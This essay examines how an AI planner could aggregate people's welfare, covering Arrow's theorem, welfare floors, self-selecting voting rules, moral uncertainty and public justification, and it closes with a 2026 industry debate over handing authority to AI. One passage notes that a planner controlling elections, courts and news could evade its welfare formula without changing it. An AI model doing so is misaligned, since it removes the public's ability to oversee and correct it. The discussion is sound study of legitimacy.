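Suppose a model has to choose which of two patients gets a kidney. Patient A would gain 4 more years of life than patient B, but B has waited 2 years longer. Ann counts a year of life as 1 and a year of waiting as 0.5, so she prefers A by 4 − 1 = 3. Bob counts a year of life as 0.2 and a year of waiting as 1, so he prefers B by 2 − 0.8 = 1.2.

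If the model always picks A, the recipient on average gains 2 more years of life and has waited 1 year less than if the model tossed a coin. The paper calls this pair of numbers, (2, −1), the model's impact. Ann's weights give her a welfare of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and Bob's give him 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The same calculation works for a model that answers thousands of questions, because each person's welfare depends only on the average impact.

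A model's internal settings usually affect people's welfare in complicated ways, but here welfare is a weighted sum of the impacts. The paper proves that the possible impacts form a convex set, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. It also shows how to work back from an impact to settings that produce it, or come as close as we like. A designer can therefore specify the welfare results they want and calculate the model from them.

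If Bob's welfare may not fall below a floor of −0.3, the planner can pick A at most 75 percent of the time. Ann's welfare then drops to 0.75, and the total drops from 0.9 to 0.45. Without a floor, the planner would accept this mixture if it counted Bob's welfare 2.5 times, because Ann's gain of 3 from A would then equal Bob's weighted loss of 1.2 × 2.5. In general, a floor acts like extra weight on the welfare of whoever would otherwise fall below it.

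The paper tests several methods, including a random dictatorship, on people's real choices in four settings. Nobody can gain by lying under a random dictatorship, and the table shows how much of the highest possible total it loses. The margin is the average gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 1 would mean that everyone always agreed.

| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average margin |
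|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Language-model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Food donations | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

These losses show roughly how much welfare a planner gives up by refusing to compare people, and the loss is larger where people disagree more. In theory it has no limit, because a random dictatorship usually follows the majority even when most people only mildly prefer one option and a few care intensely about the opposite.

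For language-model responses judged by 2,387 people, maximizing the total left some people worse off than choosing at random would have. Floors prevented this but lowered the average, and most of the drop came from protecting a small number of people.

However, the "welfare" in these tests is far from general welfare. In the kidney data, it measures how well the decisions match survey respondents' opinions, not the patients' own welfare. The units are also doubtful, because the paper relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives more influence to people who answer more consistently. The method can carry out almost any comparison a designer gives it, but it provides no way to judge whether that comparison is a good one.

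### Language models' own rankings

A language model used as a planner might have its own ranking of outcomes. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tried to fit each model's answers with a single utility scale. Larger models' answers fit better and rarely contained cycles. The researchers also calculated how the models traded one group's lives against another's, and found that some models' choices gave very unequal weight to people in different countries.

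Later work gives reason for caution about such results. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small changes in how researchers present the questions can greatly change the preferences models express. Making a model choose between two lives will also produce a preference even if the model has no settled view.

If the rankings are real, a planner built on such a model would already have a social ordering, including rates of exchange between people that nobody had chosen. Mazeika and colleagues tried to change one model's values by training it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and reported that this reduced its political bias. But an assembly's members disagree too, so somebody still had to decide how to combine their answers.

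## Whether choosing the escape is a political decision

Calling the choice of a planner's rule political could mean that it depends on values, that reasonable people disagree about it, or that it needs authorization from the people it affects. These are separate claims. Whether to torture someone for fun is a question of values, but reasonable people don't disagree about the answer. Reasonable people disagree about whether becoming a nun is good, but a woman doesn't need her neighbors' permission to enter a convent.

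A planner differs from the nun because it decides for everybody, which suggests an argument:

1. Choosing how to avoid Arrow's theorem depends on values.
2. Reasonable people disagree about those values.
3. The planner imposes the choice on everyone.
4. Nobody may impose a reasonably disputed choice of values on other people without their authorization.
5. Therefore the people the planner affects must authorize the choice.

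The third step is true of any planner with real power, though not of a simulation. The others need defending.

### What designers can't leave to the machine

Arrow proved that no rule meets all his conditions, but a proof alone can't establish which condition matters least. Robbins classed comparisons of welfare between people as value judgments, and the planner for Ann and Bob chose a different option with each unit it used. The available data limit the choice, but someone also decides whether to collect data other than rankings.

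Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that designers can't avoid value judgments by having the AI learn and follow society's values, because society has no single set of values until someone has made three kinds of decision.

The first is standing, or whose values count. Suppose a self-driving car learns how fast to drive from its passengers. They enjoy the speed, but everyone else shares the pollution and has no say. Baum cites a study in which a car's energy use per mile varied by 13 percent depending on its programming. The same question arises for children, with about a quarter of the world's people under 15, and for future generations, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive. If an AI that merited standing could copy itself, its copies could outvote humanity.

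The second is measurement, or how to find out what each person values. An environmentalist who likes to drive fast will show different values on a questionnaire than behind the wheel. Baum also cites a review of studies of how much people discount the future, which found annual rates from −6 percent to infinity. At −6 percent, a benefit of 100 that arrives in 30 years counts as about 640 today, while at an infinite rate it counts as nothing. Some of this spread comes from asking about different goods, such as money and health, but much of it seems to come from how people were asked.

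The third is aggregation, the subject of Arrow's theorem. Baum adds a difficulty that remains even with welfare numbers. One person may believe that nobody should ever be allowed to pollute heavily, and another that nobody should ever be stopped from driving as they like. If neither accepts any trade-off, an AI that measures the strength of their views gets an infinite value for each.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, concludes that designers can't just "let the AI figure it out". An AI could hold a vote on who should have standing, but somebody would first have to decide who votes. American women, for example, gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. Baum calls it circular to settle these decisions by appeal to society's values, since the decisions determine what those values are. The paper also describes an AI that follows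 the values of everyone currently alive. Someone could change that AI's goals by killing people who hold different values, and nothing in the AI's instructions would make that change illegitimate.

This is a strong argument that the choice depends on values, but Baum doesn't conclude that the public must authorize the choice. He thinks the case for following society's values is weaker than it looks, and the case for building in a particular ethical view is stronger, because designers have to make ethical decisions anyway.

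### Whether the disagreement is reasonable

Manski describes how far economists' welfare functions can be from what the public wants. Research on the best income tax, for example, has mostly assumed that people have the same preferences between consumption and leisure and differ only in how much they can earn. Economists also usually assume that people care only about their own circumstances, but people may care about how income is distributed, or about whether an action is right regardless of its results. Manski worries that some researchers choose a welfare function because it supports a policy they already favor.

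One common method adds up what each person would pay for a policy. Rich people can pay more, so their wishes count for more. Manski discusses a review that defends this method while acknowledging that a related kind of analysis would recommend moving police from a poor neighborhood to a wealthy one. The review's defense is that the winners could in principle compensate the losers, even though nobody plans to make them do it.

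The disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls suggests that this dispute is a reasonable one. The existence of a dispute isn't enough to show that, since people also disagree about evolution. Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what rational people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would hold. Both thought that everyone would agree, but Harsanyi expected them to agree on the highest average utility and Rawls on protecting the worst off. Both men knew the arguments and reasoned carefully. Manski notes that Arrow, reviewing Rawls's book in 1973, doubted that any rule could be completely acceptable to everyone, because people's experiences differ too much for them ever to share the same information.

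The theorems about welfare comparisons support the same conclusion. Someone who accepts the four ethical conditions that the utilitarian sum and leximin share can still choose either rule, and a further proof seems unlikely to show that either choice is unreasonable.

### Being right and being in charge

Someone who believes in moral truth can reply that one rule is correct whether or not people agree on it. If Harsanyi was right about utilitarianism, his opponents were mistaken, and a vote could not change that any more than it could change a result in arithmetic.

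Even if a rule is correct, no one might have the right to impose it. In 2008 the philosopher David Estlund suggested answering an expert who claims political power with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A surgeon may know that an operation would be best for you and still need your consent.

A patient who refuses surgery mostly affects herself, whereas the region can build only one project, so the surgeon's case isn't decisive. If the correct rule favors the hospital, people could die because the planner deferred to those who are wrong about it. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that an authority can be legitimate because following it helps you do what you already have reason to do. For example, you obey a good food-safety agency because it helps you avoid unsafe food, even if you haven't studied bacteria.

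But people can check a food-safety agency by counting poisonings. A planner that adds up welfare and one that protects the worst off would each succeed by its own standard and fail by the other's, so neither planner's results would give someone who doesn't already accept its standard a reason to trust it. Raz's argument therefore supports leaving an AI planner to predict what a hospital will do for each group, but gives much less support to letting it decide how much the parents' losses matter.

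Authorization doesn't make a rule right. A majority could authorize a planner to ignore a minority's welfare, and the planner would also affect children and future generations, who can't authorize anything. So a planner with power over a whole society needs authorization, but its rule also has to be morally justified.

A political decision may require less than a referendum on a formula. Manski's example of a working planner is Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which uses average valuations of health from surveys to recommend treatments for the National Health Service to fund. Few British voters could describe the scale it uses to value health, but Parliament gave the institute its powers and can revoke them.

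### Acting only where the rules agree

Sen proposed a way to act without settling every dispute about values. The planner lists all the rules that seem plausible and ranks one option above another only if every rule on the list does. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen argued that people can agree that slavery is unjust without agreeing on what a perfectly just society is.

Suppose the region adds a small clinic and a tax rebate to its three projects.

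| Option | Retirees | Parents | Commuters | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 | 1 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| Clinic | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 |
| Schools | 5 | 6 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| Rail | 2 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 2 |
| Rebate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Five options make ten pairs. Unanimity settles only two of them, since all three groups prefer both the clinic and the schools to the rebate. Ranking by total score and ranking by lowest score give the same order for those two pairs and for three more, placing the clinic above both the schools and the rail line, and the schools above the rail line. The Nash rule, with zero as everyone's benchmark, gives the same order for all five pairs.

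So the method settles half the pairs, and the planner can drop the schools, the rail line and the rebate before anyone has chosen a rule. But the method can't rank the hospital against the clinic. The hospital's total is 1 point higher, while the clinic leaves the worst-off group with 5 points instead of 1. Utilitarians and followers of Rawls disagree about which of these matters more.

The result also depends on which rules the planner includes. Suppose the commuters pay most of the taxes, and someone argues that their welfare should count three times. The rail line then scores 29, the clinic 26 and the schools 23. If the planner admits this rule, only three pairs remain settled and the rail line is a possible choice again. Leaving the rule out may be right, but it takes the kind of judgment the method was meant to make unnecessary.

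Sen's example of three children quarreling over a flute is harder still. A utilitarian would give it to the only child who can play it, an egalitarian to the child who has no other toys, and a libertarian to the child who made it. The three would disagree about who should get the flute, but they could all agree not to smash it. The method is best at ruling out policies that are bad by every standard, and a planner that did only this would still avoid many serious mistakes.

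### Using a rule to choose a rule

Perhaps the public could vote on the rule itself. Manski wants welfare functions to take account of people's preferences about how to combine preferences, but combining those preferences also requires a rule.

In the example with 23 voters, the Borda count elects C, instant-runoff voting elects A and the ranked-pairs method elects B. Suppose the voters choose among these three rules, and each judges a rule only by the winner it would produce. Each voter then ranks the rules in the same order as the candidates those rules elect. Whichever of the three rules they use to count this vote will select itself, so holding a vote doesn't settle which rule to use.

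A vote held under one rule can also replace that rule with another. Adding plurality voting, which elects B with nine first places, makes four rules, so the Borda count now gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. The Borda count gets 35 points and instant-runoff voting gets 32. Plurality voting and ranked pairs, which both elect B, get 71 between them, so however voters break the tie between the two, at least one gets 36 or more and beats the Borda count.

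Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, asked which social choice rules would choose themselves when used to choose among rules. A rule is universally self-selective if, for any preferences people have and any finite list of rival rules, it chooses itself under at least one way of breaking ties between rules that produce the same outcome. Koray considered rules that treat all options alike and choose an option whenever everyone ranks it first. He proved that such a rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial.

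A dictatorship passes because, if Ann is the dictator, her rule already gives her the outcome she likes best, so no rival rule can offer her anything better. The converse is harder to show. Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, explains that a rule which always selects itself and meets the other two conditions must satisfy independence. When there are at least three options, Arrow's theorem then implies that the rule is a dictatorship.

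Koray's test is very demanding because a rule must select itself over every conceivable rival. *Self-selective social choice functions* relaxes the test by assuming a constitution that excludes inefficient rules, and some rules without a dictator then pass. But somebody has to adopt that constitution, and the voters can't use the constitution itself to make that decision.

In 2004, Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson reached a more encouraging result about when a society would vote to replace its own voting rule. They studied yes-or-no decisions under rules that treat all voters alike, from simple majority to unanimity. According to Gafni's summary, only simple majority is stable if the same rule governs both ordinary decisions and changes to the rule.

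Gafni dropped the requirement to treat voters alike. In his model, each voter favors whichever rule makes them more likely to get their way. He found that only a dictatorship is safe from replacement among rules under which extra support never hurts a proposal and unanimous votes always prevail. This result assumes that each voter is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, and may vote either way when two rules suit them equally well.

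An example with three voters shows how majority rule could fall:

1. Under majority rule, Ann, Bob and Carol each get their way 75 percent of the time.
2. Someone proposes that a motion should pass whenever Ann or Bob supports it. Ann would win every time she was in favor, and half the time she was against, which is still 75 percent. The same goes for Bob. Carol would drop to 50 percent.
3. Ann and Bob are indifferent. If both happen to vote for the change, it passes by two to one.
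4. Ann can now pass a motion on her own, so she makes herself dictator and gets her way 100 percent of the time.

If Ann and Bob keep the existing rule whenever they are indifferent, the change in the second step fails. Bob would also vote against it if he looked two steps ahead. The theorem therefore identifies a danger but does not show that it will occur.

Most countries protect themselves by making a constitution harder to change than an ordinary law. Gafni doubts that this is always enough, because whoever controls budgets, appointments and emergency powers can make the constitution ineffective. This concern is especially serious for an AI planner. A region could require a two-thirds vote to change the planner's welfare formula, but a planner that ran the elections, the courts and the news could probably evade the formula without changing it.

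These results mean that a vote can't be the ultimate source of a rule's authority, since someone could always ask who authorized the method of voting. Authorization is still possible, but people have to accept some procedure for other reasons, such as its record, its openness to revision, or the lack of a better one that enough of them would accept.

### Letting moral theories vote

The philosopher William MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty as a Voting Problem* (2016) proposes what looks like a way around the public dispute. A person who is unsure which moral theory is true would treat the theories as voters, giving each one votes in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The proposal is for cases where the theories only rank the options and there is no way to compare how much is at stake according to each.

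Arrow's problem returns immediately, with theories in place of people. Suppose the region's planner considers three.

| Theory | Probability | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize the total | 40% | Hospital, schools, rail |
| Put the worst off first | 35% | Schools, rail, hospital |
| Put the main taxpayers first | 25% | Rail, hospital, schools |

Theories with 65 percent of the probability rank the hospital above the schools, theories with 75 percent rank the schools above the rail line, and theories with 60 percent rank the rail line above the hospital. This is Condorcet's cycle again. By Arrow's theorem, any way of combining the theories' rankings that meets the other conditions must make one theory a dictator.

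MacAskill gave up independence of irrelevant alternatives and recommended a Borda count weighted by probability. With 2, 1 and 0 points for first, second and third place, the schools get 110, the hospital 105 and the rail line 85. The planner builds the schools, although it assigns the highest probability to the theory that ranks the hospital first.

The result can also depend on how the planner divides up the options, a familiar weakness of the Borda count. If the planner lists two equally good versions of the school project, the hospital wins by 170 to 160. MacAskill recognized this problem and suggested weighting options so that splitting one doesn't increase its total influence, but the designer then has to choose the weights.

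When the value that different moral theories assign can be compared, MacAskill prefers to maximize expected moral value, much as Harsanyi's planner adds up utilities. But there is no obvious way to convert a utilitarian's unit of value into a Rawlsian's, just as there was none for Ann's and Bob's utilities.

This is a sensible way for one person to handle doubt about how to live. But a planner also needs probabilities for the theories, and people who dispute the theories will dispute the probabilities too. The method makes the designer less dogmatic but doesn't give the designer any more authority. Someone certain that the worst off come first, for example, has no reason to accept 35 percent just because a designer chose it.

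### Decisions with public reasons

In *Social Choice and Legitimacy* (2014), the political scientists John Patty and Elizabeth Maggie Penn argue that impossibility theorems such as Arrow's show why politics needs legitimate institutions. Since no procedure can make one answer uniquely right, people will always be able to object to the outcome, and a government owes them an explanation. On this view, a decision is legitimate if the decision-makers can publicly justify it by a principle, even when that principle leads to cycles.

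A simplified version of their test uses a sequence of options that ends with the decision. Each option must be better, according to the principle, than all those before it. Every option outside the sequence must be worse than something in it, so that any proposed alternative can be answered.

Suppose the region's principle is majority preference, which produces a cycle. The planner considers the schools, then chooses the hospital because a majority prefers it. Commuters and parents object that they prefer the rail line. The planner replies that a majority prefers the schools to the rail line, and that it chose the hospital over the schools. The reply is consistent, but a similar one could justify the schools or the rail line, so the test permits all three.

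The test does exclude some decisions. When the region added a park to its list, majorities preferred the hospital and the schools to the park, and preferred the park only to the rail line. The planner could choose the park only if it had considered no alternatives or only the rail line. Either way, someone could propose the schools, which beat both, and the planner could not defend its choice.

Patty and Penn's view suits the problem of regress well, because it requires an explanation that people can check but not a perfect rule behind it. It would constrain an AI planner, which would have to publish its principle and the options it considered. Mishra's proposal that developers publish their voting rules would meet part of this requirement.

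Good reasons can come from someone with no right to decide. A dictator who published a careful defense of every decree would still be a dictator. A language model can also persuasively defend almost any choice, and people may be unable to tell whether the reasons given were the ones that produced the decision. Public reasons seem necessary for a planner's legitimacy, but people also need the power to reject them.

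### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about whether people should cede decisions to AI. In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on November 25, Mills (2026) reported on a view said to be common inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. According to people familiar with internal discussions, some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

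The article also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decide less well. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, and said their judgment could derive from human values. An AI with that job would be a planner for the whole economy. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

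Rival executives had already criticized the idea. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will come to run governments and companies. He said in a lecture that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

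Amodei responded to the Axios article the same day, denying that he believed people should surrender their free will to AI and calling the suggestion absurd. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as writing that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He opposed handing governance to AI, but thought that letting AI carry out particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, was clearly desirable in many cases. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building different products.

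Axios told Newsweek that it stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the denial consistent with everything he knew of Amodei's public statements. Williams (2026) disagreed in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. The report, which relies on unnamed sources, is about employees, while the denial is about Amodei's own view, so both could be accurate.

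The executives' stated positions on authority are close. Amodei's remark about efficiency amounts to saying that better results don't by themselves entitle an AI to govern, and Estlund makes the same point about experts. None of these executives was proposing a welfare formula, so their dispute doesn't bear on which escape from Arrow's theorem is best.

Amodei's distinction between governing and performing tasks is useful, but some tasks include decisions about other people's welfare. Baum's self-driving car performs a task, yet its default speed trades the passengers' time against everyone else's air quality. One car has little effect, but a company that sets the default for millions of cars is setting a minor transport policy. Automating more tasks could produce many more such policies without anyone deciding to hand over government.

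The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build such powerful AI at all. He noted that Anthropic and a nonprofit had once asked about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but that Anthropic alone decided whether and how to use their answers. His claim that no public would vote to build the technology is an untested prediction. But his distinction between being consulted and being able to refuse is sound, and it applies equally to a planner that surveys the region's residents about their welfare and then chooses the formula itself.
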